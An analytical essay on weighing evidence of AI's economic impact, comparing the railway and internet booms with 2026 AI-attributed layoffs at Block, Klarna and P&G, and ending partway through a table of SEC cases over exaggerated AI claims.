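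By the middle of May 2027, Anthropic's shares will have about 120 daily returns, enough to estimate in the standard way how they normally move. If their daily noise has fallen to 4% by then, an announcement will still have to move them by nearly 8% to stand out.

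## Comparing with earlier technology booms

Historians can say how far investors misjudged railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s, which nobody can yet do for AI. In both earlier booms, investors paid very high prices for shares in an important new technology, and many lost most of their money. We can also compare what people claimed about demand at the time with what customers went on to use.

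### Railway shares and railway traffic

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then fell for more than four years. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had risen from £50 to £120 but were down to £20 by the end of 1849.

In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) calculated how much business Britain's railways would have needed to satisfy their investors. The railways had revenue of £6 million in 1845, and the investors' plans implied about £60 million by 1852, which was more than a tenth of Britain's national income and about as much as the country paid in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. It had grown quickly, by 14% a year, but the plans required 39%. Anyone could have compared the plans with the national tax bill in 1845, much as an analyst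 today can compare the revenue AI developers need with the total that customers might spend.

The investors had a precedent in a smaller railway boom in the mid-1830s. Share prices crashed after that boom too, but the lines opened, attracted customers and eventually paid their investors well, as Odlyzko (2010) recounts in *This time is different*. Railway revenue had since grown about tenfold, and by 1844 selling in the earlier crash looked like a mistake.

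Investors also had forecasts. Promoters employed "traffic takers", who counted the passengers and goods already moving by road and canal along a proposed route. For six large railways, Odlyzko compares the forecasts of 1836 with the results of 1843:

| | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | £5.7 million | £11.6 million |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million |
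| Yearly profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Revenue kept growing, and Odlyzko thinks that by 1845 it was within 5% to 10% of the forecasts, which is remarkably accurate for a new technology. Even so, almost everybody in 1845, including the boom's critics, believed that traffic had far exceeded the forecasts. More passengers had indeed come than the traffic takers expected, but they made shorter trips, so they brought in no more money.

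A reader of the railway newspapers could have found the mistake with simple arithmetic. Promoters in the 1830s had mostly promised returns of 10% to 15%, but by 1845 railway shares were paying about 5%. Everyone knew that building costs had doubled. If costs double and revenue matches the forecast, the return halves, which is roughly what had happened. If revenue had doubled too, shareholders would have been receiving the promised returns.

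Investors who believed the story treated new forecasts as cautious minimums. They also paid for "direct" railway lines between distant cities, although the average passenger travelled only 15 miles. Traffic on most of the new lines then fell well short of the forecasts.

Campbell takes a kinder view of the investors in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*. He finds that they anticipated short-term changes in dividends and that, allowing for these changes, railway shares were priced in line with other companies' shares for almost the entire episode. But investors failed to predict longer-term changes. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the shortage of traffic became obvious only when the new lines opened, years after investors had committed their money.

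The investors were roughly right about how big railways would become. They expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but it reached 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s. Railway revenue was £109 million in 1905. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) reports that Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles were less enthusiastic about the boom than some people, who consider it worthwhile because it left Britain with railways.

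### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a paper quoting Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET, who estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. UUNET belonged to the telephone company WorldCom and ran one of the largest networks on the internet. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998, and so did many analysts, journalists and executives. Dreazen found in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that WorldCom was the only source behind the government reports that used the figure.

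Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year. Internet traffic really had grown at about that rate in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the general public online, but in 1997 it slowed sharply. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated the traffic on the main American networks each December. The last column below shows what it would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996. (A terabyte is a trillion bytes.)

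| December | Estimated terabytes a month | With doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Coffman and Odlyzko similarly calculated from the 1994 figure that if traffic had doubled every three months since then, each American internet user would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users' modems could receive about a hundredth of that and were on for less than an hour a day.

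Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, first published their doubts in 1998, while the boom was still building. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999) estimates traffic from the bottom up. About 20 million American households had internet accounts, and each was online for about 25 hours a month at an average of 5,000 bits a second. That comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Adding at least as much again for offices gives 2,000 or more, far below 19,000.

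They also noticed that WorldCom's own figures were inconsistent. John Sidgmore, who ran its internet business, UUNET, said in one interview that each year internet revenue was doubling and the bandwidth (carrying capacity) of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Revenue per unit of bandwidth must then have been falling by four-fifths a year. UUNET had not cut its prices by nearly that much, so customers could not have been paying for most of the new bandwidth.

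UUNET's executives seem to have been describing mostly the capacity of their own network. Their listeners apparently thought the figure was for traffic, applied it to the whole internet and assumed that the growth of two exceptional years would continue. O'Dell wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling yearly while capacity grew eightfold, as Odlyzko (2010) noted in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. *Re* (2010), Odlyzko's reply on the same list, describes a 1998 conference at which the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic growth. Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither man seems to have noticed the difference.

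Some statements don't have such an innocent explanation. Dreazen quotes UUNET's chief operating officer telling the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" over the previous five years.

Many people were also wrong to believe that users would fill any capacity they were given. When the British academic network JANET doubled its link to America in 1998, it said in a press release that afternoon use had already passed 80 of the available 90 megabits a second. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the network's daily statistics and found that traffic had grown by less than a third, and that average use of the link had fallen from nearly 60% of its capacity to about 35%.

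### Why the people who knew kept quiet

Engineers at the large networks could see that UUNET's claim was false, because they watched the traffic it exchanged with them and heard from suppliers how much equipment it was buying. Years later they told Andrew Odlyzko why they had kept quiet, and he summarised their reasons in a second *off-topic* message. Some had not wanted to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others had found the claim useful, because managers who thought traffic was exploding could be persuaded to give them bigger budgets. The network company Genuity stayed silent because customers might have taken its slower growth as a sign that it was losing business to its rivals.

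AT&T's internet division was telling its customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko showed its managers that traffic was only roughly doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share while its staff thought it was losing ground. Many of them seemed disappointed. They had believed in the boom, and the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

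Outsiders had little official data. Hecht reports in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that AT&T published its traffic figures when it was a monopoly, but carriers treated such figures as secrets after the industry opened to competition. Prices are supposed to reflect scattered knowledge of this kind. In this case, a fair number of people knew the truth and two of them had published it, but share prices kept rising for another year and a half.

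### What companies built on the wrong number

In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that Crowe offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. The claim led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks.

They made a further mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to all long-distance traffic, most of which was still telephone calls and private company lines. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, gives the size and growth rate of each part at the end of 1997. If those rates held for four years, and total bandwidth in 1997 counts as 100, the result is:

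| | Bandwidth in 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and similar services | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand grew about fourfold over four years. In the same period, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre fivefold, and new equipment allowed each fibre to carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even the 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too little. The companies' plans were fairly sensible given the growth rate they believed.

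Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use after the crash. Another popular figure, that carriers used only 3% of their capacity, came from a Merrill Lynch study in March 2001. According to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, Merrill Lynch later estimated 10.7% for 2002, and representatives of a fibre manufacturer objected that such averages hide busy periods. The manufacturer had an interest in selling fibre, but the objection is fair, since even the mature telephone network used only about a third of its capacity on average. The price of bandwidth is stronger evidence of excess capacity. It fell by about 65% a year for two years, and most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy.

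Fibre technology worked very well. In 2001 engineers at Alcatel sent 3 trillion bits a second through enough fibre to cross the Atlantic. Hecht records that JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, was worth $181 billion at its peak in 2000 and later only a few billion. Better equipment contributed to the collapse, because a carrier that can send 100 times as much through an old fibre has less reason to buy new ones. An investor who inferred from the share price that optical technology had failed would have been wrong.

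### Two tests of whether investors were paying attention

A false traffic figure could mislead a careful investor who trusted the Commerce Department. Some prices of the time are harder to excuse.

In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names, usually by adding ".com", in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Companies that did hardly any business online gained about as much as those that did nearly all of it there, so investors seem to have responded to the name itself rather than to any new strategy it might have signalled.

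The gains also did not fade in the following months. An analyst who looks for a later reversal, as Zhao did after DeepSeek R1, can therefore miss excitement that outlasts the period studied.

The effect reversed after the crash. Rau and four colleagues found in 2005 that companies which removed ".com" from their names outperformed the market by about 64 percentage points over the 60 days around the announcement. Share prices had risen when companies added ".com" and later rose when companies removed it, so the two reactions can't both have reflected good news about the companies' technology.

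The clearest case involves no judgment about technology at all. In March 2000 the network-equipment maker 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about 1.525 Palm shares. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler showed in 2003 what happened on Palm's first day of trading:

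Palm's closing price: $95.06  
Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 = $145  
3Com's closing price: $81.81  
Implied value of the rest of 3Com: $81.81 − $145 = −$63 a share

The rest of 3Com was a working business with plenty of cash, and a share can't be worth less than nothing. Newspapers pointed out the contradiction almost immediately, but it lasted about two months. Traders could have profited by buying 3Com and betting against Palm, but they had to borrow Palm shares first, and so few were on the market that there were hardly any to borrow. Anthropic sold about the same fraction of its shares in November 2026. Pessimists may have had a similar difficulty in acting on their views, though that doesn't show Anthropic's price was wrong.

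### Rising and crashing without a mistake

A share price can also follow the pattern of a bubble when everybody is behaving sensibly. Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained how in a 2009 model of technological revolutions:

1. A new technology starts on a small scale. Nobody knows how productive it will be, but its failure would hurt only a few companies. Investors who own many different shares don't ask for much extra return to bear that risk.
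2. The technology does well, so investors raise their profit forecasts and prices go up.
3. More good news makes it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would now hurt nearly every company and household at once. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by owning other shares, so they apply a higher discount rate.
4. The higher discount rate eventually outweighs the good news about profits, and prices fall while the technology is still spreading.

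A simple valuation formula shows how this can happen. If profits grow by 3% a year forever, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the discount rate minus 3%. The figures here are invented:

| Stage | Next year's profit per share | Discount rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale use | $5 | 8% | $100 |
| Early success | $8 | 8% | $160 |
| Adoption across the economy | $9 | 12% | $100 |

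The price falls by more than a third between the last two stages, even though profits have risen and the technology has succeeded. Investors in the model could not have predicted the fall. We notice the pattern afterwards because we study the technologies that succeeded, and these are the ones whose risk spread to the whole economy.

Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railways before the Civil War and in the internet boom. British railways fit it less well. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) built a daily index of railway share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence that a growing chance of large-scale adoption could explain their rise and fall.

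The traffic claim looks more like one of Robert Shiller's contagious stories, since people repeated it for years without checking it, even after Coffman and Odlyzko had refuted it. Pástor and Veronesi assume that investors draw correct conclusions from what they observe, so their model can't explain why people believed the claim, the ".com" premium or the price of Palm. It may still explain part of the fall in technology shares as a whole. Under both accounts, prices can crash while use of the technology is growing, so a crash alone doesn't help us choose between them.

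A steep rise in share prices is also weaker evidence of a bubble than most people assume. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked at American industries from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Average returns after the rise were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Crashes were more common after steeper rises, occurring in about 80% of cases when an industry had beaten the market by 150 points. Heavy issuance of new shares and rising volatility were also warning signs.

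### Which figures tracked real use

In both booms, revenue and direct counts of traffic were much better guides than share prices or construction. Railway revenue more than doubled between 1845 and 1852, even though the British Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new railway in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares passed 5,000 in March 2000 and did not return to that level until 2015, but telecoms companies' total revenue and internet traffic both kept growing after the crash. Investors had been wrong about how soon customers would come (adoption) and who would profit (value capture).

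The history of the traffic claim suggests checking whether any startling growth figure measures use or capacity, whether it covers the whole market or one company, and how recent the data are. The Commerce Department's 1998 report, for example, relied on figures that ended in 1996. It also helps to work out what the figure would mean for a single customer a few years later, as Coffman and Odlyzko did.

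These questions can be applied to token use on OpenRouter, which rose 109-fold in the 18 months to July 2026, doubling about every 80 days. That is faster than UUNET claimed. Tokens measure use, so in that respect the figure is better than both UUNET's and the gigawatts of planned data centres, which measure capacity. But OpenRouter is one marketplace and has been attracting customers from elsewhere, just as UUNET was gaining market share. Applying OpenRouter's growth rate to all AI use would repeat the mistake made with UUNET's in 1998.

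AI revenue compares more favourably with revenue in the internet boom. WorldCom's internet revenue only doubled in a year when it said its bandwidth grew tenfold. Anthropic took in about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so its customers are paying for much of the growth. But its revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, which is a reason for caution. Growth in internet traffic slowed similarly in 1997, and the companies that built fibre networks kept planning for the previous year's growth rate.

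## Judging layoffs that are attributed to AI

Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not what the AI does for them. A company that says AI has replaced some of its staff makes a more specific claim, because it implies that AI can now do work the company used to pay people for. American employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

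Whether AI caused a layoff is a separate question from whether the layoff shows anything new about what AI can do. If a company lays off staff to pay for AI computing, AI caused the cut, but outsiders learn nothing about any model's abilities. The same is true if a company like Chegg cuts jobs because students have switched to ChatGPT.

### What the Challenger figures count

The 142,393 figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts employers announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the November total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers gave AI as the reason for 20,992 of these, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026), which took the figure from the firm's full report.

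AI accounted for about 21% of the 692,510 cuts announced over the eleven months. That total was 41% lower than a year earlier, but much of the fall came about because the earlier total included the huge cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025. Excluding government jobs, announced cuts fell by roughly a quarter.

A layoff can be counted as AI-related even if the employer's reason is vague. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes two cases from that month. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted it under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from the company Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing people, hospital leaders called that misleading, and Challenger recorded the jobs as "Technological Update (possibly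 AI)". The AI total therefore includes Visa's cut, which was linked to future changes in work, but excludes Montefiore's, which followed the adoption of a particular product for a particular task.

The total also includes companies that cut staff to free up money for AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the April *Challenger Report* (2026) that AI was taking the money for jobs, whether or not it was replacing the individual jobs themselves.

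Challenger counts long-term plans in full in the month they are announced. On 19 November, household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, but did not say how many jobs it would cut. *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (trend, 2026) reports that the company had earlier put its staff in these areas at 52,000, which implies 10,400 to 15,600 cuts. If Challenger used a figure in that range and counted all of it under AI, this one plan makes up between half and three quarters of November's AI total.

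The state totals suggest that it did use a number of about that size. Announced cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790. But P&G's 52,000 supply workers are spread over 35 countries, so many of the job cuts counted as American may happen abroad. Some may not happen until 2030.

The monthly count also swings far too much to track capability:

| Month | Announced cuts attributed to AI |
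|---|---|
| December 2025 | 142 |
| January 2026 | 7,624 |
| February | 4,680 |
| March and April | 36,831 |
| May | 38,579 |
| June | 14,029 |
| July | 10,970 |
| August and September | 7,423 |
| October | 1,265 |
| November | 20,992 |

(The two-month figures are differences between Challenger, Gray & Christmas' running totals.) Between May and October the count of cuts attributed to AI fell 97%, while the leading models kept improving. A single company can account for most of a month's count. The payments company Block announced more than 4,000 cuts on 26 February, and Challenger's *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) lists 4,680 AI cuts for February.

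### Reasons to name AI and reasons not to

A company that attributes layoffs to AI suggests that it is ahead of its rivals, whereas one that says it hired too many people admits a mistake, and one that blames weak demand warns investors of worse results. Investors cared about the reasons companies gave for layoffs long before AI. Oded Palmon, Huey-Lian Sun and Alex Tang found in 1997 that share prices tended to rise when companies said a layoff would make them more efficient and to fall when they blamed declining demand. In the January *Challenger Report* (2026), Andy Challenger said that the market now appeared to reward companies for mentioning AI.

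AI is also a politically safer explanation for layoffs than some others, such as tariffs. When a news report in April 2025 said that Amazon planned to show customers how much tariffs had added to its prices, the White House called the plan a hostile act. Employers attributed only 331 job cuts to tariffs in the first seven months of 2026, although Andy Challenger considered tariffs one of the factors driving layoffs (CBS News, 2026). Companies may have described cuts driven partly by tariffs as a response to economic conditions.

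Companies also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. Andy Challenger points out that naming AI can drive away current and prospective employees, and he expects companies to become more careful as regulation takes shape. Montefiore hospital had a reason to avoid the term because its new union contract would require it to meet union leaders if AI had replaced the nurses. Listed companies also have to consider whether shareholders could sue over an exaggerated claim.

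These motives can change faster than the technology. Suppose AI causes 60,000 job cuts in each of two years, and employers admit it in 30% of cases in the first year and 80% in the second. The count of cuts attributed to AI rises from 18,000 to 48,000, or 167%, although AI's real effect hasn't changed. The actual count rose by a similar amount, 160%. Andy Challenger says companies have gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it", so part of that increase probably comes from this change in messaging.

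Employers may also have attributed to AI some cuts they would once have called restructuring. Cuts attributed to restructuring fell from about 11,100 a month in 2025 to 8,200 a month in the first seven months of 2026, while those attributed to AI rose from 4,600 to 16,100. Even if relabelling accounted for the whole fall in restructuring cuts, it would explain only about a quarter of the rise in AI cuts.

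Since March 2025, the notice that larger employers in New York State must file before a mass layoff has included a box for technological innovation or automation. Employers who tick it must specify the technology, such as AI or robotics, and they gain nothing by ticking it. By that summer, hundreds of employers had filed notices, and none had ticked the box.

The blank boxes are weak evidence that AI played no part, because ticking one could bring unwelcome attention from officials, unions and reporters. An employer can also truthfully tell investors that AI lets it manage with fewer people, yet leave the box blank because no system has taken over a particular job at that site. A ticked box would be much more informative than a sentence in a shareholder letter, since few employers would tick it without a real reason.

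### Whether investors reward the AI label

Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading the day after its announcement (Kurtenbach, 2026). But Block had also published its quarterly results, with gross profit up 24%, and raised its 2026 profit forecast (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). Even without that news, the rise wouldn't show that investors believed Block's explanation for the layoffs. If each job cost $250,000 a year, cutting 4,000 would save $1 billion a year. Shareholders would welcome that saving whether AI could do the work or the work was unnecessary.

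A sound event study would compare many AI-attributed layoffs with others of similar size in the same industries, excluding any announced alongside earnings. With 50 layoffs in each group and 3% daily noise, the average stock price reactions would have to differ by about 1.2 percentage points to pass the usual significance test. This difference would measure how much a company gains by naming AI, but not how often companies do so truthfully. A large gain would be a reason to trust them less, because it would give them an incentive to name AI even when it wasn't the cause.

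### A test for a single layoff

Five questions help to show how far AI explains a particular cut:

1. Does the company name the work, the system that now does it and the date it took over?
2. Was the system already doing the work, or is the cut based on a forecast?
3. Did the company have another reason to cut, such as earlier over-hiring, weak demand or rising costs?
4. Did the output of the affected teams hold up afterwards?
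5. Did the company rehire, or move the work to contractors or cheaper countries?

Readers can usually answer the first three soon after the announcement, while the last two may take a year or more. The first is the quickest to check. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that a plan that doesn't specify which work it will redesign looks a lot like cost-cutting.

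| | Block, February 2026 | Klarna, from 2024 | P&G, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work named | Mainly software development | Customer-service chats | Manufacturing and logistics in general |
| System named | An in-house agent, goose | An assistant built with OpenAI | None in particular |
| Result or forecast | Some of each | Mostly a result | Forecast |
| Other reasons | Over-hiring | Over-hiring | Rising costs |
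| Output afterwards | Profit rose | Faster service, but lower quality | Too early to know |
| Rehiring | At least four people | Yes, in customer service | Too early to know |

### Block

Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools" had changed how to run a company. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported that the announcement of the cuts soon aroused suspicions of AI-washing, which means overstating AI's role in a product, a business or a layoff.

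Block does fairly well on the first question. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada that staff had been using goose, an agent that runs on top of large language models, for about 18 months. She said that developer productivity had risen 40% since September, and that staff had built a model for judging lending risk in a fraction of the three months it would once have taken.

But the productivity gain doesn't explain the whole layoff. If each engineer produces 40% more, the company needs 1/1.4, or 71%, as many engineers for the same output. That would justify cutting 29% of engineers, but Block cut about 40% of its entire staff, including recruiters and creative workers. Some of the layoff must therefore reflect further gains that Block expected, jobs it no longer wanted done, or both.

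Dorsey admitted that Block "over-hired during COVID", though he said this wasn't the whole explanation. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that Block was cutting jobs through annual performance reviews.

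Ahuja answered the charge of over-hiring by saying that gross profit per employee had risen from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025 and should reach about $2 million in 2026. Most of the forecast increase for 2026 comes from having fewer employees. Removing 40% of the staff raises the figure from $1 million to $1.67 million even if nobody works any faster, and the forecast 18% growth in gross profit raises it to $1.97 million. The figure would have doubled even if the departed employees had been doing nothing.

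Block's results have been good since then. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that third-quarter gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier and adjusted operating income rose 92%. It attributes almost all of the rise in operating income to lending through Cash App, Block's payment app, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. That growth shows Block could expand with far fewer people, but not that goose was doing their work. Loan losses are also rising, so it will take longer to know whether Block's lending decisions are as good as before.

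Block's spending on product development fell only 11% from a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Either Block cut a smaller share of its developers than of its other staff, or higher pay and AI bills offset part of the savings.

Block has rehired only a handful of the employees it laid off, and it attributed one of those returns to a clerical error, according to *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs* (Drecksler, 2026). In Human Resources Director's *Inside Block's major lay-off*, current and former staff insisted that AI couldn't do the eliminated jobs. They know the work better than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to defend its value.

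Twitter, which Dorsey co-founded, shrank from nearly 8,000 employees to about 1,500 within six months of Elon Musk buying it in 2022. AI agents could not yet have replaced those employees, but the site kept running. A technology company can therefore survive a larger cut than Block's without help from AI. Goose probably made Block's layoff easier, but bad overstaffing would explain the evidence nearly as well.

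### Klarna

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The company said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from eleven.

Klarna's figure of 700 jobs measured an amount of work, not layoffs. The company relied on outside firms for much of its customer service, so many of the people affected were not its employees. Its own staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left. It had laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, so it already had other reasons to shrink. It was also preparing to list its shares, which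 gave it a motive to look like an AI company.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. The original claim may still have been true, since the assistant went on answering most routine questions and Klarna wanted people for the harder ones. But conversation counts and response times had overstated how fully the assistant could replace human agents, because neither measures how good the answers are.

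### Procter & Gamble

P&G's plan is almost entirely a forecast. The company wants to automate more of its manufacturing and logistics, but it has not said which plants, countries or types of job it will cut (Sellers, 2026, *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*). The target also includes contractors.

Rising costs are an obvious alternative explanation. P&G expects higher commodity prices to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in the current financial year. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the company's promised $10 billion in savings would be new efficiency and how much would just offset energy and freight costs.

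It's also unclear how much of the automation involves frontier AI. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report, describes a programme, already several years old, to digitise and automate the supply chain, and doesn't mention AI. Factories have long replaced workers with conveyor belts, robots and ordinary software. Chief executive Shailesh Jejurikar did tell investors about a growing use of AI, but P&G could probably carry out much of this plan even if language models stopped improving.

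A reduction of 20% to 30% over four years is about 5% to 9% a year, so retirements and resignations may cover much of it. The Challenger total would be the same whether the jobs were cut through layoffs or left unfilled, because the firm doesn't separate the two. To judge the plan in 2030, an outsider would need to know how much P&G produced, how many contractors it used and which systems had taken over which jobs.

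### What the wider labour market shows

In February, Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, 2026). By early December that looked very unlikely. New claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, in the same week that Challenger reported the jump in announced cuts (24/7 Wall St., *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI*, 2026). Hiring was weaker, with employers cutting 6,000 jobs in November instead of adding the expected 90,000, but unemployment was only 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

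The AI total is also small for an economy of this size. American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, while announced AI cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026. Even if every attribution were correct and every planned cut took place immediately, AI would account for less than 1% of layoffs.

Researchers at several organisations have doubted that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when offices adopted computers and the internet. Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that if AI were doing the work of many former employees, output per remaining worker should be accelerating, and it saw little sign of this. It suspected that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news. Elena Magrini, an economist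 at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that the data still didn't show AI replacing workers "en masse".

The research firm Forrester objects more specifically that many companies announcing AI layoffs have no finished system to do the work. It predicted in late 2025 that half of these layoffs would end in quiet rehiring, either abroad or at lower pay. That is also a forecast, and Forrester sells advice to companies adopting AI. Klarna's experience partly fits the prediction, but Block's so far doesn't.

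The best evidence of a real effect concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They first found such a gap in 2025, using records from the payroll company ADP, and it remained after they controlled for events that affected all of an employer's staff. Struggling technology companies alone therefore don't explain the gap well. But such a gap can also arise because young people choose other careers, or because employers stop hiring beginners when they expect AI to improve.

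The Stanford finding is compatible with the sceptics' data, and the paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them would normally work in the most exposed jobs. That fifth would be 1.6% of all workers, and a 19% shortfall among them would be 0.3% of total employment. The Yale comparison could easily miss a change of that size.

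If the gap comes from employers hiring fewer beginners, Challenger's count would also miss it, because a company that never fills a job has no layoff to announce. The count can be too high because employers exaggerate AI's part in the cuts they announce, and too low because AI removes jobs that were never advertised.

### When a layoff is evidence of capability

A layoff is a costly signal only for a company that needs the people it dismisses. If its AI can't do their work, customers will notice and profits will suffer. A company with many idle employees takes much less of a risk. With invented probabilities of making a large cut within a year:

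| | If AI can do the work | If it can't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with no spare staff | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Overstaffed company | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |

Someone who starts out 50% confident that AI can do the work should become 86% confident after the first company's layoff, but only 56% confident after the second's. Dorsey's admission of over-hiring therefore makes Block's layoff weaker evidence about AI, even though the admission makes him more believable in general.

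Even a cut that AI clearly caused usually reflects a capability that AI has had for some time. Klarna announced its assistant's results almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, and anyone could have tested that model on customer questions in the meantime. Block had been using goose for 18 months before the layoff and had published its code. Companies take time to try a system, connect it to their records and decide that they can manage with fewer people, so layoffs tend to lag well behind the technology. The absence of layoffs is also weak evidence against capability, since a company may use AI to produce more with the staff it has.

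A layoff could reveal something new about AI capability if it involved work that public tests suggested AI couldn't do, or a model that outsiders couldn't use. Outsiders would still need figures on the quantity and quality of the work before and after the cut, over a period long enough for mistakes to show up. Such figures would be much better evidence than the number of jobs cut, and a company that had them could publish them without dismissing anyone.

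## Checking AI claims in earnings calls and filings

Most companies that tell investors about their AI announce no layoffs. Their executives describe what their products do and what AI saves them, in official filings or on earnings calls, where they discuss quarterly results with analysts. Outsiders can rarely verify these claims, but American regulators can demand internal messages and question staff, so their cases are a good record of how companies exaggerate.

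### What regulators found

The main American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brought or joined most of these cases:

| Company and year of charges | Claim | What the authorities found or allege | How it came out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such AI | SEC examination | $225,000 penalty |
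| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | SEC investigation | $175,000 penalty |
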